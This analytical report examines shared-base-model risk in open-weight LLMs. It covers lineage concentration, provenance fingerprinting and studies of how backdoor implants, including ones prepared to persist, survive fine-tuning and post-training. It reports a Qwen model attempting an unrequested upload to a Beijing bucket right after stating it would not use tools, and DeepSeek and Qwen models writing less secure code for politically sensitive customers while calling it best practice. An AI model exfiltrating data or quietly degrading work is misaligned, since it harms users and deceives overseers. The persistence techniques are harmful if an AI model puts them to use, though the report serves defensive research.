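Of the 109,211 models traced in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (Ma, Quan and colleagues, 2025), 98,436, or 90.1%, descend from 161 root models. Twenty-six roots have family trees more than 1,000 models wide. The study began with 3,859 applications from Hugging Face, about half of which listed the models they used, 2,975 models in all. A program then found the rest by following the fine-tuning labels on each model's page to its parents and children.

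The sample starts from models that somebody has put into an application, so it is not random. Such models are more likely than most to have many relatives. The sample also includes image models, and the model used in the most applications was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator. Ma and colleagues selected the 161 because each had a tree more than 100 models wide, so they unsurprisingly account for most of the total.

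The fact that 90% of models come from 161 roots doesn't by itself show that one fault would reach a large share of the ecosystem, because 161 is a large number of separate points of failure. If the 161 trees were all the same size, a fault in one root would reach about 0.6% of the models, and H across roots would be about 0.005. The real trees are far from equal in size, so a fault in the root of the largest would reach more than that.

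Whether to count 161 roots or two families depends on how the fault entered the models. One example is the blue lantern phrase in Heron, the invented family from the first section.

If an employee slips the phrase into the post-training of Heron-8B-Instruct, the fault is limited to that checkpoint (one saved set of weights) and models derived from it. Derivatives of the raw Heron-8B and of every other size are safe. If the phrase was in web pages that Alder used for pretraining, every size trained on the same text is at risk, along with the instruct versions made from them, though the poison may not work at every size. If Alder's management decided to plant the phrase, or a government ordered them to, the fault could be in everything Alder releases from then on.

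H depends heavily on whether the unit is a family or a checkpoint. If Qwen's 69% came in equal parts from 20 checkpoints, each would have 3.45%, and together they would contribute 20 × 0.0345² = 0.024 to H instead of 0.476. Even with all of Llama's 11% on a single checkpoint, H would be about 0.04, equivalent to about 28 bases with equal shares.

Some checkpoints are much more popular than others. Six small Qwen3 models, out of 66 in that generation, were downloaded 32.9 million times in February 2026, about a fifth of Qwen's total for the month. Some checkpoints are also built from others. Alibaba post-trained the raw Qwen2.5-7B to make Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so a fault in the raw model can also reach the Instruct model's derivatives if it survives that post-training.

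Datasets are the hardest unit of concentration for outsiders to map. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data required by the standard definition of open-source AI. Outsiders can usually tell which checkpoint a model started from, but not which other checkpoints were trained on the same data.

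The family-level index seems to be the right index for measuring exposure to a deliberate implant by the publisher, but it greatly overstates exposure to a careless mistake in one training run.

### What the labels miss

Grouping models by publisher can understate how far a fault might spread, because some publishers build on others' weights. In *Models don't have passports*, a study by the networking company Cisco and a firm called VAIL, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked at 46 models that the chipmaker NVIDIA had released under its Nemotron brand. According to the models' documentation, 27 started from Qwen weights, nine from Llama weights and ten from NVIDIA's own, so sorting them by publisher would put 36 of the 46 under the wrong base.

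A derivative can be several steps removed from its base model. NVIDIA made AceReason-Nemotron-7B from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek had made from Alibaba's Qwen. AceReason-Nemotron-7B is therefore not an independent backup for a company that runs a Qwen model, because both are built on Alibaba's weights. 华尔街见闻 reports that Hugging Face found that most American open releases above 100 billion parameters in the first seven months of 2026 were also adaptations of Chinese models, including quantized and hardware-specific versions.

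NVIDIA disclosed where its models came from. The base_model tag relies on every uploader doing the same, and it can fail in several ways.

Lambert and Brand count a derivative only if the parent it names is on their list, so they miss a fine-tune whose uploader names only a hobbyist's fine-tune as its parent. This loss is probably modest. *Economies of Open Intelligence* attributes 7% of downloads to models two or more derivations deep, and Ma and colleagues found that most family trees go no deeper than two levels, though one, from a Cohere model, reaches forty.

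An uploader may also leave the field blank, so the count could miss many derivatives. Hugging Face had 2.96 million public model repositories at the end of July 2026, and the 151,448 labeled Qwen derivatives are 5% of them. Many of the others are image or speech models, or have no parent. Nobody knows how many are unlabeled derivatives.

The unlabeled derivatives could raise or lower H. Suppose, for illustration, that the labeled derivatives are half of all language-model derivatives. If the unlabeled half comes from many small families, Qwen's share drops from 69% to 34.5% and H drops to about 0.12. If the unlabeled half is all Qwen, its share rises to 84.5% and H rises to about 0.72. The true value is unlikely to be at either extreme, but the range is wide enough that the second decimal place of H is not reliable.

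Someone may hide a model's parentage, for instance to sell a lightly modified Qwen as an original model. Chang and colleagues tested two tools that look for traces of the parent in the model itself. Cisco's tool compares statistics computed from the weights. VAIL's tool condenses each model's output scores on the same fixed input into a fingerprint.

For each Nemotron model, they then counted the Qwen models among its closest matches in a catalog. If fingerprints were unrelated to family, Qwen models would make up 14.9% of the 100 closest matches in VAIL's catalog of 1,159 models. They made up 28.1% on average for Nemotron models with Qwen weights and 3.9% for those with Llama weights. Cisco's tool, which has a smaller catalog, gave 20.9% and 0%, respectively, against an expected 12.0%. Traces of the original family therefore remain detectable after another company's post-training.

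These group averages are not enough to establish that any single model is based on Qwen. Among the Qwen-based Nemotrons, VAIL's figure ranged from zero to 54%, so at least one had no Qwen model among its hundred closest matches. NVIDIA's own models averaged 20.4%, above the expected rate, although they contain no Qwen weights. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data, which might explain the resemblance, but Chang and colleagues could not separate that from other causes, such as the make-up of the catalog.

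The study also checked its fingerprints against lineages that NVIDIA had already published. Researchers commonly do this because they have nothing better to check against. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026), which develops another method for tracing parentage, treats an uploader's own statement of the base model as the most reliable ground truth. These methods have therefore been tested mainly on models whose makers disclosed their origins. A maker who wants to hide a model's origin can also alter the weights to distort the comparison.

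## How much of an implanted behavior survives fine-tuning?

A model's lineage shows which faults it could have inherited, but fine-tuning may have removed some of them. In published experiments, clean fine-tuning usually removes most, but seldom all, of an ordinary implant's effect. An implant designed to withstand later training sometimes survives almost intact. None of these experiments measured how many of a base model's real derivatives would keep an implant.

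### Why clean training can leave an implant in place

Suppose the hospital fine-tunes Heron-8B-Instruct, blue lantern implant included, on a few thousand questions about appointments and aftercare. Training lowers the loss, a measure of how far the model's answers are from the examples. None of the examples contains the trigger phrase, so the model's response to it doesn't affect the loss, and training doesn't directly discourage that response. The response can still change as a side effect, because the weights that produce it also help to answer ordinary questions.

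Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, express this side effect in a formula. Let L_b be the implant's own loss, which is low when the trigger reliably produces the unwanted behavior. Let g_b be its gradient, the direction of weight changes that raises L_b fastest, and let g_c be the gradient of the loss on the user's clean examples. A small training step of size η moves the weights by −ηg_c, so

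L_b after the step ≈ L_b before the step − η (g_b · g_c)

A step of the hospital's training weakens the implant if the dot product of the two gradients is negative, strengthens it if the product is positive, and leaves it unchanged if the gradients are perpendicular, since the product is then zero. Zhan and colleagues put ordinary implants into three Qwen coding models and measured a negative product in all three, so clean training should weaken those implants.

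How much of the behavior survives also depends on how strong the implant was before fine-tuning. Among variants of one model with nearly the same gradient alignment, the weakest implants still worked on 23% of triggered inputs after fine-tuning, and the strongest worked on up to 95%. The formula explains the direction of the effect better than its size because it covers only one small step, while the gradients change over thousands of steps.

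Fine-tuning also barely changes many of the weights. *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured this in models that control robots. The parts that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that read the robot's own position and produce its movements. A chatbot has no separate part for movements, so the ratio may not apply there, but a short fine-tuning run usually leaves a chatbot's weights close to their starting values.

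A model can stop acting on a trigger but still recognize it. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of a Qwen3-8B model after training had restored its normal response to a trigger. They still found traces of the trigger's meaning in the middle layers, though this doesn't show that the behavior would come back.

### Success per attempt and survival across derivatives

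Nearly all of these experiments report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the unwanted behavior appears in one model. The blast radius depends on the survival rate, the share of derivatives in which the behavior still appears at all. The two can differ a lot. Suppose Heron has 100 derivatives. If the phrase works on 20% of attempts in every derivative, the average attack success rate is 20% and the survival rate is 100%. If it works every time in 20 derivatives and never in the other 80, both rates are 20%.

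The first case may well be worse, because attackers can often try again. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, an attacker who tries 32 times has a better than 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once. At 2% per attempt, the chance is still 48%.

Real attempts are not fully independent. Zhan and colleagues ran their models with the randomness turned off, so their figures measure how many contexts the trigger works in. A failed attempt would fail again if repeated word for word, so the attacker would have to vary the surrounding text.

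Measuring a survival rate also requires a cutoff for how often an implant must fire to count as working. An implant that fires 3% of the time is nearly useless to an attacker who gets a single try at a hospital's chatbot, but it may be good enough for one who can put the trigger phrase in a code library that thousands of coding agents read.

Published terms don't always match this distinction. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines persistence as the attack success rate after fine-tuning divided by the rate before it. One implant that worked on 53% of attempts at release and 54% after the first round of fine-tuning therefore has a persistence of 100%. That figure describes one model and doesn't show how many derivatives would keep the implant.

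### Poisoned pretraining text and the publisher's own post-training

An implant introduced during pretraining must survive the publisher's post-training to reach users. Hu, Hu and colleagues tested this from start to finish in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026). They trained models of three sizes from scratch with the Qwen3 architecture, each on 100 billion tokens of web text. About 500,000 poisoned documents supplied 0.1% of the tokens.

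The team then post-trained every model on clean data, first with example answers, then with pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning on command-line tasks that a program could check. This produced agents that run commands on their users' computers. The implanted behavior was to download a script from the attacker's address and run it.

One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic". (Several of the researchers work at Anthropic.) Such a path can appear in a user's request without the attacker's help. The other trigger was a rare string of unusual punctuation marks, which the attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. For each trigger, the team ran about 1,000 prompts 32 times each and counted a prompt as a success if at least one run produced the malicious command.

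| Model size | Ordinary-text trigger, success within 32 attempts | Rare-string trigger, success within 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These numbers look higher than single-attempt rates would. If every run had an independent 8% chance of success, about 93% of prompts would succeed at least once in 32 runs. The reported numbers also come from the more effective of two kinds of poisoned document. The other kind gave 3.2% for the ordinary trigger and 0.0% for the rare string in the largest model.

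The clean post-training did very little to remove the implant. In the largest model, the ordinary trigger succeeded 92.0% of the time after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. The success rate was low before the first stage, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the raw model not yet knowing the format in which an agent issues commands. So post-training enabled the attack by teaching the model that format.

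Ordinary testing would not have exposed the implanted behavior. The largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. After post-training, they matched the reference command exactly on 11.5% of command-line tasks, compared with 11.9% for the clean model. Without the trigger, poisoned models produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of runs, and clean models never produced it.

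The gap between the two triggers is hard to interpret because the test prompts differed in more than the trigger. The file path was part of the user's own request, whereas the rare string was in a block of text attached to an unrelated task. In the ordinary-text condition, the implant worked equally well on new paths and on paths from the poisoned documents, so it did not depend on memorized paths.

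It is less clear whether an outsider could do this to a real publisher. Half a million documents is a lot for an outsider to slip into a corpus, although an insider could do it easily. With only 2,500 documents, the rare-string trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts in the largest model, compared with 20.0% at the full dose, but this was a single training run. The team did not try smaller doses with the ordinary trigger. The attack succeeded more often in larger models, but the largest had four billion weights, which is small by current standards. The experiment also left out midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training in which many publishers now concentrate on high-quality text.

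Still, the result makes it plausible that a fault in a raw model would survive the publisher's post-training. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), an earlier and better-known experiment, also suggests this. Hubinger and colleagues implanted behaviors in models and then applied safety training. According to Huang and colleagues' summary, some of the behaviors survived training on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs chosen to make it misbehave. The adversarial training may even have taught the models to recognize their triggers more precisely.

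### Fine-tuning by users

Zhan and colleagues come closest to the situation of the hospital and the software company, which both start from the publisher's finished model. They implanted a behavior in three coding models, which then leaked credentials on all 100 triggered test inputs, and then trained the models as an unsuspecting developer would. After 3,000 updates on clean examples of programming work, the trigger still worked on 8% of inputs in the 3-billion-weight model, 20% in the 7-billion one and 7% in the 30-billion one. Unlike in the pretraining experiment, the largest model did not retain the most of the implanted behavior.

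Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (*MetaBackdoor*, 2026) found that more survived. Their implant made a model reveal its operator's standing instructions once the input passed a certain length. After they fine-tuned the model on an unrelated task, sorting news articles by topic, the attack still succeeded about 40% of the time. The model sorted articles about as well as one fine-tuned from a clean base (91.55% against 91.68%), so its owner would have had no reason to be suspicious.

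Small differences in procedure can change these results considerably, so none of the percentages should be treated as a constant of fine-tuning. Zhan and colleagues also ran their experiment with an earlier split of the data, which allowed some overlap between the attacker's examples and the developer's. With that split, 40% of the implanted behavior survived in the 7-billion-weight model, compared with 20% in the main experiment, and 49% survived in the 3-billion-weight model, compared with 8%. In the main experiment, moving the trigger to the earliest possible place in the conversation cut the success rate in the 7-billion-weight model from 20% to 2%.

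### Implants that an attacker prepares for fine-tuning

All these figures describe implants that were not prepared to survive later training. A publisher that plants a behavior on purpose knows that users will fine-tune the model, and it can prepare the implant before release. In the main experiment by Zhan and colleagues, preparation raised the share of implants that survived from 8% to 21%, from 20% to 74% and from 7% to 37% for three models, listed in order of size. The simulated attacker knew what kind of work the developer would train the model on and what software would surround it, but had none of the developer's data.

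Cui and colleagues report the highest survival. They fine-tuned models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights in two rounds, first on clean data from the sentiment-classification task the implant was tied to, then on programming and mathematics with some of the sentiment data mixed in. Their prepared implant, P-Trojan, still worked on 99–100% of triggered inputs. Two older methods ended below 30%. A third stayed at 51–55%, but it had only worked on 49–69% to begin with.

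Zhou and colleagues compared INFUSE, a prepared implant for robots, with an older method. After clean fine-tuning, INFUSE scored 95.3% on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, and the older method scored 31.7%. On a real robot arm, INFUSE scored 79.8% and the older method 36.6%.

| Experiment | Clean training after the implant | Unprepared implant or older method | Prepared implant |
|---|---|---|---|
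| Zhan and colleagues: 3, 7 and 30 billion weights | Programming work | 8%, 20%, 7% | 21%, 74%, 37% |
| Wen and colleagues | Sorting news articles | About 40% | Not tested |
| Cui and colleagues: 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights | Sentiment, then programming and mathematics | Below 30% for two methods, 51–55% for a third | 99–100% |
| Zhou and colleagues: simulated robot | New robot tasks | 31.7% | 95.3% |

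The rows are not directly comparable because the implanted behaviors differ in difficulty. In the P-Trojan experiments, the model only had to give a fixed refusal. The robot study measured an attack's success by the extent to which the robot failed its task when the trigger, such as a blue mug, was in view. Making a robot fail is easier than making an agent issue one particular command. The older robot method also assumes that the attacker can influence the user's fine-tuning, so a test without that influence puts it at a disadvantage.

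Implanting a behavior can also visibly damage a model. The 30-billion-weight coding model originally solved 101 of 300 benchmark problems, but only 20 with the unprepared implant. An owner who compared that with the published score would notice the drop. But the poisoned pretraining text caused no such drop, so owners can't count on this warning.

The comparison within each row is more informative. In all three experiments that tested a prepared implant, it survived much better than the unprepared or older ones. A survival figure for careless implants is therefore a poor guide to how well an implant would survive if its publisher wanted to keep it working. The accidental faults and outsiders' poison described earlier would not be prepared for a particular kind of fine-tuning, though the pretraining experiment shows that how an outsider writes the poison also affects its survival.

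### The user's choice of training

Further training helps remove an implanted behavior if it includes new examples. Zhan and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on the original examples for another 3,100 updates, which lowered the behavior's success rate only from 20% to 17%. From a point near the end of that run, another 800 updates on the same examples left the rate at 16%, while 3,100 updates on new examples reduced it to 2%. Novelty may not explain the whole difference, because the run on new examples was longer and those examples recorded failed attempts at programming problems, whereas the original ones recorded successful attempts. They also didn't test whether the model still performed its intended task well.

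Efforts to preserve a model's old skills can also preserve the implant. When Cui and colleagues left the sentiment data out of the second round, P-Trojan's success in the 1.5-billion-weight model fell to 67%, and accuracy on the sentiment task fell to 81%. Mixing the data back in restored them to 100% and 88%. The hospital doesn't have Alder's training data, but it might well mix general conversation into its own to maintain the chatbot's conversational skills. If the implant depends on those skills, mixing in that data could preserve the implant too.

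How much of the behavior survives also depends on the training method. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that, at a low learning rate (the size of each training step), an installed behavior eroded most when training continued on the same adapter that had installed it. The behavior eroded less when training used a fresh adapter on the merged model or updated all the weights. A user who downloads a finished base model can use only the two methods that eroded it less, because the publisher's adapter, if there was one, is already part of the weights.

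Reinforcement learning has so far made little difference. After fine-tuning, Zhan and colleagues trained their models on programming tasks for 150 steps of reinforcement learning. Success rates for the unprepared implants went from 8% to 7%, 20% to 20%, and 7% to 8%. They report a similar result from *Malice in Agentland* (2025), in which reinforcement learning made agents better at their tasks but left the attack success rate essentially unchanged. The short training may partly explain Zhan and colleagues' result. They also used a learning rate 100 times lower than in fine-tuning, so the weights probably changed very little.

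### The closest measurement to a survival rate

Huang and colleagues ran 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B. In each, they implanted one behavior, fine-tuned the model again, and classified what had become of the implant. About 56% of the implants were gone, meaning that the original behavior appeared on no more than 5% of triggered inputs. In roughly 15% of cases the implant persisted, with success above 15%, and in 10% it survived in part. In the other 19% the trigger still worked but set off a different behavior. (The paper gives 19, 10 and 15 without a unit, and they match its total of 44% only as percentages.)

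About a quarter of the implants still produced their original behavior often enough to count. This is the closest these studies come to a survival rate, but estimating the blast radius requires a different one. The researchers used the second round of fine-tuning as a defense, installing a trigger they knew in the hope of overwriting the first, which the hospital would not do. The experiments also varied both the implant and the later training, whereas the survival rate of the blue lantern phrase would come from a single implant in many different derivatives.

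The experiments suggest that an attacker can improve the odds that an implanted behavior survives by planting several. When Huang and colleagues put two to four implants into one model, later fine-tuning erased only about 36% of them. In the single-implant experiments, they added a second step, training the model to ignore a trigger they had installed themselves, and this removed almost all the original implants that were left. An owner who suspects an implant is therefore much more likely to remove it than one who fine-tunes for other reasons, even without knowing the attacker's trigger.

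Some weaknesses that nobody planted in a base model also survive fine-tuning. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found that attacks developed on a base model work better on its derivatives than attacks developed on unrelated base models. Anyone who downloads an open-weight base model can look for such weaknesses.

### Adaptations that these studies did not test

The fine-tuning in these experiments was mostly short, and some developers do far more. Zhan and colleagues mention Composer 2, a coding model that Cursor built from the open-weight Kimi K2.5 using continued pretraining, a short fine-tuning phase and large-scale reinforcement learning. Continued pretraining, which is further next-token training on a large body of text such as medical journals or Japanese web pages, could move the weights much further than a few thousand examples do. So could reinforcement learning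 that runs much longer than 150 steps. Either might erase an implant that survived the experiments, but these studies tested neither on users' derivatives.

They did not test merging either. A merge could in principle bring back some of an implant that both parents had mostly lost, because averaging two derivatives halves each fine-tuner's changes but leaves the base weights at full strength. If the two sets of changes are equally large and unrelated in direction, the merged model is only about 71% as far from the base as either parent.

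Quantized copies get no further training, so an implant in the base model would presumably reach most of them at close to full strength, apart from the effects of rounding. An average over fine-tuning experiments would leave these copies out and so understate the survival rate across derivatives.

The largest omission is testing on large numbers of real community derivatives. People train these models on all sorts of data, with different methods and for very different lengths of time, and a handful of laboratory recipes can't represent that variety. Researchers could estimate how often a behavior survives without repeating everyone's training. They could train a harmless test behavior into their own copy of a popular base, subtract the original base's weights from those of each published fine-tune, and add the difference to the altered copy. They could then test a few thousand of the resulting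 models for the behavior. The survival rate would be approximate because fine-tuning the altered copy directly would have produced somewhat different weight changes.

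## Has a shared base model already caused a shared failure?

The laboratory experiments make a shared failure plausible, but they don't show that one has happened. The main candidates come from two sets of findings about Chinese models. In both, researchers reported unwanted behavior in a published base model, but neither establishes that other people's derivatives behave the same way.

### What would count

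A failure counts as shared if a base model and several independently developed derivatives show the same unwanted behavior, and there is evidence that the derivatives inherited it from the base. Suppose the hospital's chatbot and the software company's coding assistant both obey the blue lantern phrase. The obvious explanation is that both inherited the behavior from Heron, but it could also have come from a public dataset that both developers might have used. To check, someone could repeat the hospital's fine-tuning on a model from another family. If that chatbot ignores the phrase, the hospital's data probably didn't cause the problem.

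This standard doesn't require intent, so an accidental habit can meet it too.

The closest case so far is the flagged sentiment classifier that Nguyen, Le and Babar traced. Some of its derivatives inherited its unsafe file format, but the study doesn't show that anyone exploited this packaging flaw, so it is a shared vulnerability rather than a shared failure.

### A Qwen model's attempted upload

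On 26 October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere published *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, about Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an Alibaba model that had tried to send a file to Beijing. Alibaba had released it two months earlier. By 27 October, people had downloaded the model more than three million times (Cornelißen, 2026, *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*).

Cohere was testing the model on CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark in which AI agents do a security analyst's work. The task was to write a rule that detects an attack in which someone downloads a malicious script with curl, a command-line file transfer tool, and then runs it. *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model instead listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had and read the network settings. It then tried to upload a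 test string to a storage bucket on Alibaba Cloud in Beijing, just after writing in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. The upload failed because the test environment had no internet connection.

The upload contained only the test string, not the file list or the network settings (Franzen, 2026, *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'*). Cohere saw the behavior in fewer than one in 100,000 calls. When Cohere reran the prompt, the model wrote a correct rule.

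Cohere said it could not tell whether the attempt was deliberate or left over from training, and it did not accuse Alibaba of planting the behavior. Alibaba was not immediately available for comment, according to the Reuters story *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (AsiaOne, 2026). Cornelißen reports that Alibaba had not answered VentureBeat or The Register either as of 27 October.

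### A habit from training

The main innocent explanation is that the behavior is a side effect of agent training. Publishers train agents partly in sandboxes, isolated environments where the model practices running commands. If Alibaba's sandboxes used Alibaba's own storage, the model could have learned to put files there and might occasionally do so in the wrong setting. Cohere listed this possibility, and Adam Karvonen, a researcher at Truthful AI, guessed that it was the right one. The AI developer Eugene Cheah asked whether a future Cohere model would deserve the same suspicion if its code pointed back to Cohere's training environment.

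According to Cornelißen, The Register reported that the model's reasoning also referred to an earlier conversation that never happened. This looks more like confusion than planning.

Other critics suggested that the model was trying out the activity its rule had to detect, perhaps to see what traces it left in the logs. This explanation fits less well because the rule concerned downloading and running a script, whereas the model tried to upload a string, which nobody had asked it to do.

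VentureBeat looked for the bucket after Cohere's announcement and got an error indicating that it did not exist. It may have existed when Cohere ran the test. If it never did, Alibaba could hardly have been using it to collect data. But a stranger might be able to register the unused name and receive whatever the model uploads later.

Cohere ran a follow-up test that is harder to interpret. It gave the model part of its own earlier output, ending in an unfinished command, and had it complete the command hundreds of times. Between 23% and 36% of the completions pointed to the address from which servers on the big American clouds fetch their temporary access keys. Cohere read this as an attempt to steal credentials. When Cohere added the option that makes curl save a download to disk, the share of completions with a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share with a host on Cohere's watchlist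 rose from 0.5% to 23%.

These tests do not measure how often the model would do any of this without help. A command that saves a download needs an address to download from, so a jump to 92% is roughly what one would expect of any competent model. If both figures are shares of all completions, watchlist hosts went from about one in eight addresses to one in four, a much smaller increase than the rise from 0.5% to 23% makes it appear. The 0.5% is also probably only a handful of completions.

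Cornelißen notes that the 64 addresses the model generated also included Amazon and Microsoft hosts and some placeholders. The one trace that Cohere published ends before the result of the upload. Cohere released no comparison with Llama, gpt-oss, DeepSeek or its own models, so the behavior may not be unique to Qwen. Cohere also has a commercial interest, since it competes with Qwen to sell models to businesses and governments. In the same post, it called on governments to set requirements for where models come from.

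The original attempt remains unexplained, since Cohere says it happened without any such prompting. But it involved one model on one occasion. Nobody seems to have published a test of the quantized copies and coding derivatives of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next available on Hugging Face. Cohere released its reproduction script, so anyone could run it on those derivatives and on unrelated models. The script only has a model continue a text, so a match would be evidence that a derivative inherited the tendency, but not that it would act on it.

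### One call in 100,000

For a single user, a rate this low is close to negligible. But suppose that a base model's derivatives together make ten million tool calls a day and all of them keep the habit at one call in 100,000. That gives about 100 attempted uploads a day, or 36,500 a year. (Cohere's own example is ten million agent turns a week, which would give up to 100 attempts a week.)

If 1,000 derivatives share those calls equally, each makes 10,000 calls a day and attempts an upload about once every ten days. An owner who noticed an attempt would probably take it for a glitch, without knowing that the other 999 derivatives were doing the same thing.

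The low rate also makes the behavior hard to detect. A test of 10,000 calls has a 90% chance of missing it. A tester needs about 300,000 calls per model for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and comparing several derivatives with several unrelated models would take millions of calls. That may be one reason no such comparison has appeared.

The figure of 100 a day is very rough. It seems to rest on a single observed upload, which gives a 95% confidence interval from a fortieth of the estimate to between five and six times the estimate. That upload also happened during a file-transfer task, on a machine where the model could run commands. The hospital's chatbot has no command line and could not upload anything. Fine-tuning might weaken the tendency in some derivatives, and an owner who blocks outgoing connections by default would stop the uploads whatever their cause.

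### Less secure code for some customers

Blocking connections does not help with the second set of findings, because there the damage is in the code that the model writes.

CrowdStrike, the security company behind the 2024 outage, published the first of these findings in November 2025. It tested DeepSeek-R1 on 50 coding tasks and varied the description of the customer or setting in 121 ways. Five runs of each combination made 30,250 tests, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*. Without a politically sensitive description, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. The figure was 27.2% when the prompt mentioned Tibet, and mentions of Falun Gong and Uyghurs had similar effects, Cyber Security News reports.

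CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* describes a request for code for a financial institution in Tibet. DeepSeek-R1 wrote secret values directly into the code, handled user input unsafely and produced invalid PHP. It nevertheless described the code as following "PayPal's best practices". The same request without the mention of Tibet produced secure code. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* describes another case, in which the model built a web application with an admin panel but no authentication, so anyone could get in. When the researchers resubmitted the request with a neutral customer, the model included authentication.

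Each of the 121 variants had only 250 tests. If the Tibet figure comes from one of them, its margin of error is five or six percentage points, so the eight-point increase is imprecise. Some of the 121 variants will also have high results by chance, although chance alone would be unlikely to produce them for Tibet, Falun Gong and Uyghurs in particular.

One possible cause is emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area also makes it behave worse in others. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and Lawfare considers the concern justified for Chinese models. Training a model to avoid certain topics might also make its work worse when those topics come up. CrowdStrike cautioned that other models may have their own trigger words.

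DeepSeek-R1 sometimes planned an answer to a sensitive request and then refused to write the code. SecurityBrief UK reports that this happened even when researchers ran the open model directly instead of using DeepSeek's app or online service. The refusals therefore come from the weights, which derivatives inherit.

The consulting firm Booz Allen later found that three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told the code was for the US government. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder had the largest increase, 130%. This summary comes from Luria (2026), *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It*, which reports a further experiment by Hirundo, a company that sells a service for removing such behavior from models.

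Hirundo had Qwen3-Coder repeatedly build the same web service, changing only the customer named in the prompt. Users could sign up, log in and store a secret. Hirundo then attacked each working application with exploits from BaxBench, an open benchmark. Applications for a US defense contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than those for a Chinese one. When the customer was a Hong Kong democracy group, a flaw that exposed each user's secrets to all the others was 28% more common. The US contractor's applications were still more likely to be hackable when the prompt asked for secure code.

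These percentages are relative increases, so the strength of the evidence depends on the starting rate. Hirundo built 190 applications for each of these customers. At that sample size, a rise from 50% to 59.5% would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance, while a rise from 70% to 83% would clear it easily. Hirundo's 19% is also far below Booz Allen's 130%. Hirundo counted only flaws that a working attack could exploit, which may explain much of the difference, but the two studies also named different customers.

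Hirundo's result loosely replicates Booz Allen's on the same model. But all three companies sell security services, so a replication by a university group would be stronger evidence. The similarity between DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Coder can't come from a shared base, because neither descends from the other. Similar legal requirements or overlapping training data might explain it.

Hirundo also tested one derivative, a copy of Qwen3-Coder whose weights it had altered to remove the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. All three gaps disappeared. Luria treats this as proof that the weaker code came from the weights and that removing the political alignment fixes it. The second conclusion needs a control, because other changes to the weights might also have made gaps of this size disappear. Hirundo could have tested a second copy given a similar amount of unrelated training.

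A derivative made to remove the behavior is also a poor guide to ordinary derivatives. Running the same experiment on unrelated developers' existing fine-tunes of Qwen3-Coder would be more useful. A few hundred applications per customer might be enough, which is much less work than searching for an event that happens once in 100,000 calls.

### Has a publisher planted a hidden behavior?

None of these investigations documents a deliberate implant by a major publisher. Political censorship in Chinese models is presumably deliberate, but it is too easy to notice to count as hidden. Luria reports that Hirundo classed 89.8% of one Qwen model's answers on politically sensitive topics as censored or aligned with the party. The weaker code is much harder to notice, but nobody has shown that DeepSeek or Alibaba intended it. Cornelißen finds no evidence of intent behind the attempted upload either.

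The lack of a documented case is only mildly reassuring. Cohere came across the upload during a routine benchmark, and the code studies tried obvious political keywords. Neither approach would likely find an implant that responds only to a phrase like "blue lantern at noon".

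## Do different base families fail independently?

DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Coder both wrote weaker code for some politically sensitive customers, although neither model descends from the other. Shared failures like this matter to a hospital that wants a backup chatbot on a second base family. The backup helps most if the two chatbots fail independently, meaning that the chance of both failing is the product of their separate chances.

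Language models' ordinary mistakes are far from independent, and switching families helps only modestly. Whether a second family also has a deliberate implant depends on who planted it and how.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Software engineers once hoped to make systems more reliable through N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the system uses the output that the majority of versions produce. If three versions each fail independently on one input in 1,000, the majority fails on only about three inputs in a million.

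Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities, working from the same specification and without communicating, each wrote a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million random inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would allow. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds to attacks on the study by supporters of N-version programming. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later analyzed the faults and concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to prevent correlated failures.

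Programmers don't have to copy each other for this to happen. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies an explanation from the 1980s to AI systems, namely that some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose a separately written program fails on input x with probability θ(x). The chance that two such programs both fail on a random input is the average of θ(x)², which equals

(average of θ)² + variance of θ

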